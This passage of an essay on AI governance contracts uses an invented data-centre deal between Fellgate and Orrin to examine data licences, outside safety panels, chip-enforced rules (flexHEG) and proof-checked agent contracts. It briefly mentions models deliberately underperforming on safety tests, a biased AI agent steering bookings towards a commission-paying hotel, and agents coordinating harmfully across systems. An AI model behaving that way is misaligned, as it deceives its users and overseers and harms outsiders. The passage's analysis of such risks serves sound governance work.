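| Compute | stops, unless the developer finds other chips | cannot be trained until the developer finds other chips |

A data supplier has the most leverage before training begins. Afterwards, it can only threaten to withhold data from the next model, which may still matter because developers replace their models quickly. But a data supplier usually has less leverage than a data centre operator, because developers can often do without one publisher's books and few can easily replace a data centre.

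Fastcase had more power than a publisher that delivers its books once, because it supplied Alexi with new court decisions every day. It stopped supplying them on 3 December 2025. Two weeks later the court refused Alexi's request for a temporary order on access to the updated data, according to the law firm Proskauer. But stopping the updates did not disable what Alexi had already built. Fastcase has also asked the court to order the destruction of Alexi's trained data and model weights, according to LawFuel's *Clio’s Fastcase sues Alexi over AI training and Trademarks*.

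A licence could give a data supplier the right to have the model's weights destroyed, and so some of the power of a compute owner. But the supplier of even a small part of the data could then threaten to have a model that cost billions to train destroyed unless the developer met new demands, so few developers would sign.

Deletion could even make a safety problem harder to fix. To retrain its model in 2029, Orrin might need much of the original data, and it would want to check whether that data had contributed to the problem. If a licence had expired and Orrin had deleted the files as promised, it would have to manage without them or buy them again, perhaps at a much higher price. A better licence would let Orrin keep a locked copy solely for safety research and for retraining a faulty model. Microsoft notes in the commentary on its template that the parties can add a separate, more limited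 right to keep the data after the agreement ends.

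## How can a contract leave the safety requirement to be set later?

A filter for training data needs a list of known dangers, and a list written in January 2027 could not have included the property that researchers described in 2029. But Fellgate and Orrin could have agreed on who would decide what to do about a new danger, and what limits that decision would have.

O'Keefe recommended this approach in 2019 for agreements that people sign before advanced AI exists and want to keep working afterwards. He separates three problems. Someone who tosses a coin is uncertain about the result but knows both possibilities. Someone who rolls a die without knowing how many sides it has can't say whether a seven is possible, which he calls indeterminacy. Someone moving to Uzbekistan for the first time knows what will happen but can't plan for it well, because the place is unfamiliar. A drafter can deal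 with the coin by writing one term for heads and another for tails. That method fails for the die, which is closer to the problem Fellgate and Orrin face.

O'Keefe concludes that the parties should agree in advance to be bound by some decisions that someone will make later, with better information, and should set standards that limit those decisions. The law requires limits, and a company with $10 billion at stake would also be unlikely to promise to obey whatever order it was given. O'Keefe calls his tools signposts and does not apply them to chips or data, so the applications to Orrin below are illustrations.

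### Options and duties to renegotiate

An option keeps an offer open. In O'Keefe's example, a landowner offers to sell for $5,000 within 30 days, and the buyer pays $100 to stop the owner from withdrawing the offer. Orrin could buy the right to suspend its contract for six months without owing the $1 billion fee. In 2029 it could use that right without having to convince anyone that the new property mattered.

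Fellgate would charge a lot for this. If the companies think there is a 30% chance that Orrin will need the option, it costs Fellgate $300 million on average, less whatever it can earn by renting out the idle chips. Fellgate would also charge more because Orrin could use the option when business was slow. O'Keefe's own reservation is that the contract must fix an option's terms at signing, and the holder can then only use it or not, so six months would be too short if retraining took a year. The option also reduces what Orrin would pay to stop, but doesn't oblige it to stop.

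A duty to renegotiate is more flexible. O'Keefe quotes a 1994 model petroleum contract from Qatar, under which a new law that affected the contractor's finances would oblige both sides to negotiate an "equitable solution" that kept the contract's economic balance. He also reproduces legal scholar Klaus Peter Berger's list of 19 duties that such a clause usually implies in international contracts, including producing relevant information, giving reasons for proposals and avoiding needless delay. Berger also thinks that, except in an emergency, neither side may settle the matter by its own actions while the talks continue. On that view, Orrin probably could not finish training the disputed model while the two sides were still negotiating whether it should.

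The talks can still fail even if both parties negotiate in good faith, and O'Keefe warns that bargaining power may have shifted since signing. Newly independent countries, for example, reopened concessions that colonial governments had granted on very generous terms. That shift arguably made the result fairer, but a supplier that gained power from a chip shortage could use it for any purpose. O'Keefe suggests setting a default that restores the original balance of power, such as a large payment by the stronger party if the talks collapse. To set this default, Fellgate and Orrin would have to guess in 2027 which of them would be stronger in 2029.

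### Letting an outsider decide

If the parties might not agree, they can name someone to decide for them. O’Keefe discusses three common arrangements.

| | Who decides | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert determination | a specialist | quick, cheap and informed | very hard to correct a mistake |
| Dispute board | usually three neutral experts, in place from the start | the members already know the project | costs money even when there is no dispute, and may just split the difference |
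| Arbitration | a tribunal under rules the parties choose | courts in most countries enforce the result directly | awkward when many parties are involved or one won't cooperate |

Expert determination seems well suited to technical questions, and the AGI panel that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on in 2025 was a version of it. Its finality helps end disputes but also makes mistakes hard to correct. O'Keefe notes that English courts will set aside an expert's decision only on narrow grounds, such as fraud, partiality or a serious departure from the instructions. If an honest expert had wrongly cleared Orrin's model, the decision would therefore have stood. The winning party may also need a court or tribunal to make the other side comply.

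Naming the expert at signing is risky because that person may have died, retired or acquired a conflict of interest by the time of the dispute. Conflicts would be common in AI, where many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that make them. It's safer to name an organisation to choose the expert, and to check that it is willing. An English court has no power to appoint an expert if the contract provides no working method of appointment.

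Dispute boards, which are common on large construction projects, suit Orrin better. Their members follow the project from the beginning and are used to applying vague terms such as "workmanlike quality". The parties can make a board's decision binding until an arbitrator reviews it. Orrin would then have to stop at once but could challenge the decision later, which is the right order if the danger is serious.

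### Contracts that fix the process and leave the product open

Companies regularly sign contracts for products that neither side can describe. *Contracting for Innovation* (Gilson, Sabel and Scott, 2009) examines three such contracts. Each sets out how the companies will share information and settle disagreements, and the companies use that process to work out what the product will be. As they work together, each learns how capable and cooperative the other is. Either would have to learn this again with a new partner, so both have a reason to behave well even where a court could not make them.

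In the most extreme case, the tractor maker Deere and the parts maker Stanadyne signed a five-year supply agreement that did not oblige Stanadyne to make any parts or Deere to order any. Deere relied instead on a programme that graded its suppliers on quality, delivery, technical support, cost and "wavelength", which included attitude and communication.

The contract closest to a safety agreement is one from 1999 between Warner-Lambert, a large drug company, and Ligand, a small biotechnology company. They wanted drugs that act through the body's estrogen receptors but did not know which compounds would work. Drug developers typically start with 5,000 to 10,000 compounds, and regulators approve only about a fifth of the drugs that reach human trials. The contract dealt with this uncertainty in stages.

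1. Ligand did exploratory research for 15 months, mostly with Warner-Lambert's money. The project then ended unless Warner-Lambert gave notice that it wanted to continue.
2. If it continued, research went on for another three years. In both periods, a committee with three members from each company directed the work and had to decide unanimously. Disagreements went to Ligand's chief executive and the head of Warner-Lambert's research division.
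3. Warner-Lambert could abandon the research, but it then had to stay out of the field for a time. If it soon took one of the joint compounds towards human trials on its own, it owed royalties.
4. Once they had a promising compound, the committee's role ended. Warner-Lambert paid for the trials and decided alone which drugs to develop, although it promised "diligent efforts".
5. If Warner-Lambert dropped a compound, Ligand could usually develop it instead.

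Ligand received money for its researchers' time, payments for reaching milestones and a share of any sales.

The last step solves a problem from Tirole's example of the research unit, whose customer could falsely call an innovation useless to bargain down the price. If Warner-Lambert tried this, Ligand could take the compound to another company. It would only have to convince the new partner that the compound was worth developing, not prove what Warner-Lambert really thought of it.

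If the committee must decide unanimously, a sceptical member can refuse to agree until the others produce more evidence. When unresolved disputes go to their superiors, managers who dislike explaining a quarrel have a reason to settle it themselves.

Gilson, Sabel and Scott's *Braiding* (2010) argues that courts should enforce contracts like these only lightly. A judge can tell whether a company withheld data it had promised to share, but not what drug the two companies would have invented if it had shared the data. In a dispute between the drug companies Eli Lilly and Emisphere, a federal court limited the remedy to ending the agreement and keeping the scientific information gained so far.

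Fellgate and Orrin could set up a similar committee to revise Orrin's safety tests every few months, instead of relying on the g-mean² score they chose in 2027. But Warner-Lambert and Ligand both wanted a drug that worked, and neither could sell one until a regulator had reviewed it. Fellgate and Orrin have a weaker shared interest in safety, so even if their committee members work well together, they might all agree to ignore the new property.

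### How good is the evidence?

Gilson and colleagues developed their theory from three contracts and said they did not know how far it would generalise. In *Braided Agreements and New Frontiers for Relational Contract Theory*, Jennejohn looked for the same pattern in American weapons contracts. During the Civil War, the navy relied almost entirely on personal relationships when it ordered the ironclad *Monitor*. The builders promised to deliver the ship in 100 days for $275,000. The navy then demanded a full refund if it failed, and the builders accepted after an official assured them that the navy did not intend them to suffer.

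By the end of the twentieth century, the Defense Department sometimes used a very formal process called alpha contracting. It chose one supplier, and together they wrote the description of the work, the request for a proposal and the proposal. For the Joint Stand-Off Weapon, a missile, a chart separated the government's fixed requirements from the items the two sides would work out together. A board with five main representatives from each side had to approve any change to the draft contract, another board handled costs, and a panel of senior officials and executives supervised both.

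Jennejohn considers this good evidence for the theory, because the government often uses the process with contractors it has known for years. The government could have relied on the threat of withholding future business, but it built an elaborate structure. The evidence that the structure increased trust is weaker, since it comes from studies connected with the Defense Department. The missile case also concerns how the parties negotiated a contract, which is easier than cooperating under one for five years. Still, Fellgate and Orrin could copy the chart. They could settle the duty to stop and the sharing of costs in 2027 and leave the tests to be set later.

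Other findings are less favourable. Jennejohn (2015), in *The Private Order of Innovation Networks*, found that many alliance agreements lack these mechanisms where the theory predicts them. He argues that companies worry about a partner's opportunism, but also about technology leaking and teams failing to coordinate, and that they design contracts for the mixture of problems they face. In a review for the legal website Jotwell, Scott, one of the theory's three authors, accepted that these concerns were an important addition but described the empirical results as preliminary.

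Leaks matter for AI because a data centre may have several competing tenants. Jennejohn (2022) found that companies in highly innovative markets use formal contracts more as they become better connected, since the connections that spread news about a partner's reputation can also spread its secrets. If Fellgate's engineers sat on Orrin's safety committee, they would see results that Orrin's rivals would want. A committee of outsiders bound to secrecy would reduce the risk of leaks, but Fellgate would learn less about its customer.

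### What flexibility costs in grievance

Leaving a decision open in a contract can make the parties resentful, as Hart and Moore argue in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2008). They assume that each party feels entitled to the best outcome the contract allows. A party that gets less feels aggrieved and retaliates by "shading", which means keeping to the letter of the contract while withholding cooperation that nobody can enforce.

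Suppose a panel may decide how much of a $1 billion fee Orrin owes for idle capacity, from nothing to all of it. Orrin feels entitled to pay nothing, and Fellgate feels entitled to the full amount. If the panel chooses $600 million, Orrin is aggrieved by $600 million and Fellgate by $400 million. Any other figure would produce the same total. If each side's shading costs the other a fixed share *s* of its grievance, then

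total loss from shading = *s* × (highest possible payment − lowest possible payment).

With *s* at one-fifth, the loss is $200 million. If the contract limits the panel to a payment between $400 million and $600 million, the loss falls to $40 million. A fixed payment would eliminate the loss in this model, but the companies could no longer adjust the payment to the facts.

Fehr, Hart and Zehnder published a laboratory test of this theory in 2011. Buyers traded with sellers whose costs were usually low but were high about a fifth of the time. A rigid contract fixed the price in advance, so trade was impossible when costs were high. A flexible contract let the buyer choose a price from a range after learning the seller's cost, so trade was always possible. Sellers could respond to a price by delivering poor quality. Doing so reduced the seller's earnings by 5 points and the buyer's by 40, so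 a seller who cared only about money would never do it.

When costs were low, sellers delivered poor quality in roughly 6% of trades under rigid contracts and 25% under flexible ones, even though the flexible contracts paid them more on average. Perhaps sellers accepted the fixed price in a rigid contract as fair because competition among them had set it. Under a flexible contract, they could see that the buyer had chosen not to pay more.

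Large companies may be less likely than people in a laboratory to withhold effort out of resentment, but Orrin could retaliate about as easily. A safety panel needs Orrin's engineers to explain odd results and suggest better tests. Orrin could keep all its promises while answering every question literally, without context, and a day before the deadline. The panel would then find it much harder to judge the model.

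In *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness*, Hart and the lawyer Frydlinger propose a way to reduce the grievance while keeping the flexibility. They recommend that the parties adopt guiding principles at the start, such as loyalty, honesty and equity, and use them whenever the contract has a gap. If both sides already agree on what is fair, they should have more similar expectations about any new decision. The paper's main example is a contract between a Canadian health authority and a group of hospital doctors, whose relationship had become very bad.

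For Fellgate and Orrin, equity could mean that neither company should profit from a safety halt. Fellgate would then pass on some of what it earned by renting out the idle chips. This rule is more useful than a general promise to be fair, because the companies could work out its consequences in advance. The evidence for guiding principles still comes mostly from individual cases, without similar contracts for comparison. The principles also cover only what the two parties owe each other, so Fellgate and Orrin could be completely loyal to each other and still release a dangerous model.

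### Borrowing somebody else's standard

The parties can incorporate by reference a document that someone else maintains, which makes it part of the contract and saves them from writing the requirement themselves. The contract has to identify the document clearly, and New York courts take this seriously. As with references to law, the contract should also specify whether the reference is to the text at signing (a frozen reference) or the text "as amended".

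A document frozen in 2027 would almost certainly not mention the new property. A document incorporated "as amended" might add it in 2029, but whoever controls the amendments can also remove protections.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage the risks of increasingly capable models, shows how a company's safety commitments can change. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if adequate safeguards were not in place, but a rewritten version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped it. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

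Suppose a cloud provider had signed a contract in 2025 requiring Anthropic to follow its own policy "as amended from time to time". If Anthropic had continued development without adequate safeguards in January 2026, it would have broken the contract. By March, under the amended policy, it could have done the same thing without breaking the contract if a rival was close behind. The amendment would have weakened the provider's protection even though the contract's wording stayed the same.

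A reference frozen to the old version would have preserved the pledge, but the provider would have had no right to the risk reports that the new version relies on. Anthropic would also have owed its supplier a pause that it no longer promised the public, and might have asked to renegotiate.

The parties could choose a document that neither of them controls, such as a technical standard. The people who write it would have less reason to weaken it for Orrin's benefit, though developers often help to write industry standards. Alternatively, the contract could require Orrin to follow its own policy, including any later amendments except those that an independent panel finds less protective. The panel would have to compare different kinds of safeguard, but it could use the evidence available at the time.

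### A clause for Fellgate and Orrin

The following invented clause combines several of these tools. Fellgate and Orrin could have signed it in January 2027.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A review begins if a named scientific body warns of a new risk in models like Orrin's, if Orrin reports such a risk, or if two panel members request a review. |
| Decider | A standing panel of three experts decides by majority. A named outside organisation appoints them. They may not work for either company during their terms or for two years afterwards. |
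| Limiting standard | The panel may order only what is reasonably necessary to prevent death, serious injury or comparable harm on a large scale. It must choose the least disruptive measure that will work. It may halt training for no more than nine months over the life of the contract. |
| Interim measures | Orrin stops training the affected models within two days, for up to 30 days, and keeps its records. It may continue to serve customers unless the panel finds an urgent danger. |
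| Cost sharing | Orrin pays half the fee for idle capacity during the first six months of halts, and the full fee after that. |
| Exit | If Orrin disobeys the panel, Fellgate must stop supplying capacity for training, and Orrin still owes the full fee. If nine months is not enough, either company may end the contract, and Orrin pays Fellgate $1 billion. |

The contract limits halts by time because months are easy to count, whereas the companies could argue for years about how many sales Orrin had lost. A fixed division of the fee gives them less to resent. Fellgate must act on the panel's decision, so Orrin cannot pay it to do otherwise. The automatic halt is risky for Orrin. If a false alarm idled the whole data centre for 30 days, Orrin would lose a month and pay Fellgate about $82 million for nothing.

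On 2 April 2029 the scientific body warns that models without the new property are far more likely to cause serious harm. Orrin stops training its newest model by 4 April. The panel confirms that the model lacks the property, decides that closer monitoring or limits on what the model can do would not be enough, and orders Orrin to retrain it. Retraining takes six months, so the capacity is idle for about seven months, including the review.

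The full fee for seven months would be about $1.17 billion. Orrin pays $670 million and Fellgate gives up $500 million, less whatever it can earn from other tenants. Orrin also loses sales, but by early November it has a safer model, and the companies have dealt with a danger that neither could have described at signing.

### Where the clause fails

This result depended on outside researchers finding the property. Suppose Orrin's staff had noticed something odd in 2028. Reporting it would have stopped their training run for a month and might have led to a much longer halt. Staying silent would have had no consequences for Orrin until somebody else found the problem. The contract could punish Orrin for concealing evidence, but this might discourage it from looking for any. The panel could ask for test results, but it would have to know which tests to request.

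A different kind of danger exposes more weaknesses. In October 2030, researchers find that AI agents from several developers have begun to coordinate in their customers' systems. Each model passes its own safety tests, but the harm arises only when many agents interact. The scientific body issues a warning about "populations of agents".

Orrin's lawyers say that this is not a warning about "models like Orrin's", but the review begins anyway because two panel members request it. Orrin stops training, but the agents already at work keep running. The panel can order Orrin to withdraw them if the danger is urgent, but many run in other companies' data centres, where Fellgate can't switch them off. Orrin's competitors also have agents in the same systems and have no duty to obey the panel.

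Orrin then argues that the limiting standard lets the panel order only measures that are necessary to prevent the harm, and that nothing Orrin does alone will prevent it. The panel might reply that fewer agents would mean less harm. Both readings are plausible, and the drafters in 2027 had no reason to choose between them because they were thinking about a defect in a single model.

Even if the panel wins that argument, it has already used seven of its nine months. Its power to halt training ends in December 2030, whether or not anyone has found a solution. Fellgate may then end the contract, but it would give up about $2.2 billion in remaining fees in return for $1 billion and whatever a new tenant would pay. Orrin could then move to a provider whose contract had no such clause.

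The companies could have removed the nine-month limit, but then Fellgate's lenders would not have known how long the data centre might be only partly paid for. The companies could also have applied the panel's orders to everything Orrin did anywhere. Orrin could have made that promise in one sentence. If it broke the promise in another company's data centre, Fellgate could cut off Orrin's access to Fellgate's chips and sue, but Fellgate would have trouble showing what it had lost from the breach.

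## Can chips be sold with rules that are updated after delivery?

The panel in Fellgate and Orrin's clause depends on Fellgate to switch off the machines, and it has no one to do this in anyone else's data centre. If the chips enforced the panel's rules themselves, the rules could apply wherever those chips were running. The contract of sale would specify how the rules can be changed but leave their content open, much like a contract that refers to a document "as amended".

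*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware, called flexHEG, that could allow chips to be sold with rules that are updated after delivery. The proposal is mainly meant for governments that want to limit dangerous training without showing each other their research, so the examples with Fellgate and Orrin are illustrations.

### The parts of the chip

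The design adds a second, smaller processor to each AI chip or group of chips. This guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything connected to it, so it can read the data going in and out and stop the chip from working. A sealed enclosure surrounds both. In the simplest version, the enclosure only shows that somebody has opened it, which may be enough if inspectors visit. In a stronger version, tampering erases the chip's secret keys and can permanently disable the chip. Rules about future use need the stronger version, because an owner who no longer minded being caught could otherwise remove the guarantee processor and keep using the chip.

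The guarantee processor also has to determine what the chip is doing. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes four ways to do this. The processor can keep logs for an auditor to read. It can infer the type of work from signals such as power use and traffic between chips. The developer can declare each operation, and the processor can rerun a random sample to check the declarations. The developer can also be required to use approved software that makes forbidden work impossible.

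Even counting the computation behind a model is difficult, because chips that exchange results can count the same operations twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single running total, B's would be 3,000, including A's 2,000. A would then add that 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. In Petrie and Aarne's design, chips avoid this by sending each result with a list of the chips that contributed to it and the latest count for each. For a million chips, the list takes up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data that chips normally exchange.

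### One update, from proposal to installation

Suppose Fellgate's chips had these parts and the contract named five signers: Fellgate, Orrin, the chip maker, the safety panel and a government regulator. Petrie and Aarne suggest that different updates could need different majorities. In this example, a new rule would need four signatures, and changing a number within an agreed range would need three.

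After the scientific body's warning on 2 April 2029, the panel proposes that every large training run include a weekly test for the new property and stop if the model fails. The update then goes through these steps.

1. The panel's engineers write the rule as a program and give it to all five signers to inspect.
2. Each signer that approves uses its private key to sign a short digital fingerprint of the program. Changing the program would change the fingerprint, so nobody can alter the rule afterwards without invalidating the signatures.
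3. Fellgate loads the program and its signatures onto the chips. It can do this without connecting them to the internet.
4. Each guarantee processor calculates the fingerprint again and checks the signatures. It ignores duplicates and anyone not on its list, and accepts the program only if at least four valid signatures remain.
5. The next operating licence names the new version as the minimum. A chip with an older version stops working.

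The last step is necessary because Fellgate and Orrin could otherwise leave the update uninstalled. The chip needs a fresh licence at regular intervals and stops if none arrives. A remote "stop" signal would not solve the problem, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the signal.

Petrie and colleagues give three months as an example of the time between licence renewals. If Fellgate had renewed the licences on 1 April, Orrin could have continued under the old rule until about the end of June, even though the invented contract gave it two days to stop. Weekly licences would shorten the delay, but a late one could idle the whole data centre and cost Orrin about $5.5 million a day. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering frequent licences through a link that carries data only inwards, which would save work without exposing Orrin's secrets.

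The choice of signers also needs care, because if *k* of *n* signers must approve an update, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can block it.

| Signatures required, out of five | Signers who can block a rule |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 |

With four signatures required, Fellgate and Orrin could together block the new rule, and both would save money by doing so. The contract should therefore require only three signatures, so that the two companies would need a third signer to block a rule.

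### Who should hold the keys?

The maker of a phone or laptop normally signs its updates alone. A chip maker could do the same, and it would know the hardware well enough to act quickly. But every buyer would depend on it for permission to keep using chips they had already paid for. It could charge for each renewal, or obstruct customers that were designing their own chips. This is the hold-up that Orrin feared from Fellgate, except that the maker could do it to the whole industry.

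A government has more reason than a chip maker to protect the public, and voters or courts may be able to restrain it. But it could use the licences to punish a company for its politics or to help a domestic competitor. It might be able to do either without refusing a licence. Petrie and colleagues note that if chips must confirm their location by exchanging signals with a trusted site, whoever runs the site can disable a particular chip by not answering it.

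Petrie and colleagues prefer that several major states approve each rule in a worldwide system, so that none could use the rules for its own political ends. Joint control risks deadlock. If licences expire, a state whose approval is essential can threaten to shut down every chip unless it gets something in return. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) includes an option to extend the current rules when the approvers disagree. That would keep the chips running, but a state that liked the current rules could keep them by refusing to approve any change.

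Joint control with an independent panel seems best for Fellgate and Orrin, provided the current rules remain in force during a disagreement. In a lasting deadlock, Orrin could train a model without the new property, so the contract would still need the panel's ordinary power to order a halt.

### What exists, and what needs new chips?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) rates 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative. The ratings vary widely, for example among the monitoring mechanisms.

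| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Cloud providers' billing and usage records | currently deployable |
| Identifying AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signs | currently deployable if the customer cooperates, otherwise near-term |
| Checking who customers are | near-term |
| Measuring a data centre's power use | currently deployable for rough detection, near-term for identifying AI |
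| Counting operations securely on the chip | requires R&D |

The first four don't need new chips. One system for identifying AI training was 95% accurate across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested such systems against customers who try to disguise their work. Nvidia's H100 chips already have counters that track operations, but they are meant for finding faults and would be a weak defence against a dishonest owner. Ansari finds that the mechanisms most useful for checking an international treaty are also the least mature.

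Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure metering, and that it would take another four years before enough of the chips were in use. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years for new chips with built-in flexHEG hardware, made up of one to four years to change the designs and 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop mattering at the frontier. If chip makers had begun when Fellgate and Orrin signed, these chips would have become dominant between late 2030 and late 2034. That is after the new property appears in 2029, and possibly after Fellgate's contract ends in December 2031.

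If Fellgate wants to add the hardware to chips it already has, Petrie and Aarne think the most promising way is to replace the network card, which carries data between groups of chips. An attacker may find it easier to separate an added part from the chip than a built-in one. Changing the software permanently installed on existing components would be quicker but usually need the manufacturer's help. Ordinary software can already produce evidence of how someone trained a model, but it can't stop the owner from running something else.

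Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside team would need $10 million to $100 million to develop a working version that fits leading chips. That is very little compared with the cost of a data centre, so development time is probably a bigger obstacle than the research budget. They also guess that developers would normally tolerate a 1–2% increase in data-centre costs, or about 5% if a regulation required it. A 2% rise in Orrin's fee would cost it an extra $200 million over the five years.

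### Congress and Nvidia turn to location

The chip rules closest to becoming law in the United States are about smuggling. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. The bill would make the Commerce Department require safeguards that show whether advanced chips sent abroad have reached a forbidden destination such as China. It would not require location tracking or a remote off switch. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) lists three options: inspections, statements from companies, and signals from the chips themselves.

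By early December the bill was close to passing. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. They also attached the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of more advanced chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. None of the three was law yet.

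The March text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the department a year to impose the requirement, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". This fixed reference would seem to exclude a better technique invented six months later, a problem that also arises in contracts. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal experience, also objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced, so a smuggler might have time to prepare.

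The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has publicly called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm this. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track the chips' location for US government audits.

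These measures could help develop the technology for checking chips after a sale and make such checks routine. But none would let anyone add a training rule to a chip in 2029. The Chip Security Act also would not apply to Fellgate's chips if its data centre were in the United States.

### What can a chip measure?

Location is fairly easy to check because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted site sends the chip a message and times the reply:

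greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2.

If a chip's reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Slow equipment can make a chip seem further away than it is, but never closer. Petrie and colleagues expect this method will usually identify the country a chip is in, but not the building.

Other technical facts about the computation are harder to establish. The hardware could show how many chips worked together, roughly how much computation went into a model, and perhaps which data or training methods the developer used. It could also certify that a specific test was run on a particular model and report the score without revealing the model.

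Orrin's chips could certify a g-mean² score, but they could not establish that the score was a good measure of honesty, or that the model hadn't underperformed on purpose. Petrie and colleagues regard designing tests that withstand deliberate underperformance as a very difficult open problem. They also expect many safety properties to be too imprecise, at least at first, for a chip to check automatically when a developer is trying to evade the rule.

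The hardware can't detect what people intend to do with a result either. A model that searches a program for security flaws does much the same computation whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues therefore suggest combining the chips with other ways of gathering evidence, such as inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. The US Senate has passed a separate bill that would pay informants 10–30% of the fines collected for illegal chip exports, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

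Rules about training also miss capabilities that a model gains afterwards. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that a model can become more capable if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts at each problem. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training in one design might take only 10²⁴ in another that does more work per answer. A rule for training runs above 10²⁵ operations would miss the second model. Ansari examines 20 mechanisms for governing models in use and finds that 15 draw on commercial technology, but that none is adequate if a powerful state runs the model and wants to evade control.

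### Machine-checked terms still need a specification

Suppose the chips were perfectly secure and enforced every rule exactly as written. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes something close to this for AI agents that book services, make payments or handle documents. The parties write their contract in a formal language, and before each action the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the action complies with it. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

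In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip. The agent may spend at most €2,000, may send the family's passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent requests one, and the hotel gets a 5. A second request returns the same rating, so the agent has to book another hotel. The Airlock doesn't need to detect the agent's bias, because even a biased agent can't prove a false statement.

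The budget is easy to define formally, but it is hard to define what makes a hotel suitable for a family. For such questions, Ciliberto and colleagues have the parties appoint an "expert", which may be a particular AI model with fixed instructions, and agree to treat its verdict as true. If that model gave a filthy hotel an 8, the agent could prove that the booking complied. Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcement "cannot repair an agreement that says the wrong thing", a point they credit to Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield.

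Fellgate and Orrin could use the same method for a spending limit, or for a rule that Orrin must never train on a named dataset. They could also have made the monitorability score a formal condition in 2027. But in 2029 Orrin would have proved that its new model met every condition in the contract, even though the model lacked the new property. An AI expert chosen in 2027 might not have helped either, because its instructions would also have been two years old. The parties would need to let somebody replace the expert or rewrite the condition, so they would still have to decide who signs the update.

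Formal terms have an advantage once somebody has written the requirement. The proofs show that the conditions hold even if the agent is malicious, as long as the Airlock works and its descriptions of the agent's tools are accurate. A court, by contrast, usually acts after a breach. Machine checking is therefore more useful for carrying out the panel's decisions than for making them.

### Privacy, lost sales and political misuse

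A processor that reads everything a chip does could expose a developer's most valuable secrets. Petrie and colleagues reply that the processor could analyze the details on the chip and report only a conclusion, such as that a model used less than a certain amount of computation. The original idea for flexHEG offered more privacy, because no authority would have known who owned the chips. Petrie and colleagues now think early versions will probably need occasional inspections, and therefore a register of owners and locations. The developer would lose some privacy, but it would reveal much less than if it handed over its training records.

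Chip makers worry that foreign customers will buy elsewhere. *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of an NBC report published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, describes this worry and a reply from three technology companies, which told Congress that better verification would increase sales and speed up export approvals. The companies acknowledged that they develop location-tracking technology and would benefit from the anti-smuggling bill. Their argument is plausible for countries where the US government would otherwise block a sale, but weaker for customers who can already buy the chips freely and would gain nothing by accepting a new restriction.

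The danger of political misuse is harder to answer. Petrie and colleagues admit that a worldwide system for controlling compute would have "significant potential for abuse". One remedy is to use chips that can report on their use but cannot stop it, which gives the authorities no new power to shut anyone down. But the chips would then provide only evidence, and Fellgate would have to stop Orrin by ordinary means.

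Another remedy is a baseline ruleset, a short list of uses that nobody can ever forbid. If Orrin's licence lapsed, it could keep serving hospitals and banks with approved models while its training stopped. To make this promise credible, the parties would have to store the baseline where no later update could change it without the owner's cooperation. But if a model on the list approved in 2027 turned out in 2029 to lack the new property, Orrin could then keep running it whatever the panel decided.

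## Will buyer and seller enforce a term that protects outsiders?

A safety rule in a contract or on a chip protects the public only if somebody insists on it. Fellgate and Orrin would bear little of the harm from an unsafe model. Most of it would fall on people who did not sign the contract, such as hospital patients whose records an AI agent had destroyed. The two companies can also normally drop any term of their contract if they both agree.

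### A saving of 3 and a loss of 30

Suppose the contract requires Orrin to run an extra test before it releases a model. The test costs Orrin $3 million and spares outsiders an expected loss of $30 million. Fellgate neither gains nor loses from it. Orrin offers Fellgate $1 million to waive the test. The results, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| | Orrin | Fellgate | Outsiders | Everyone |
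|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orrin runs the test | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Fellgate waives it for 1 | −1 | 1 | −30 | −30 |

Both companies prefer the waiver, although it costs the companies and outsiders together $27 million more than the test. In principle, the outsiders could pay Orrin $3 million to run the test, but if ten million people share the loss, each has only $3 at stake, and most of them have never heard of the contract.

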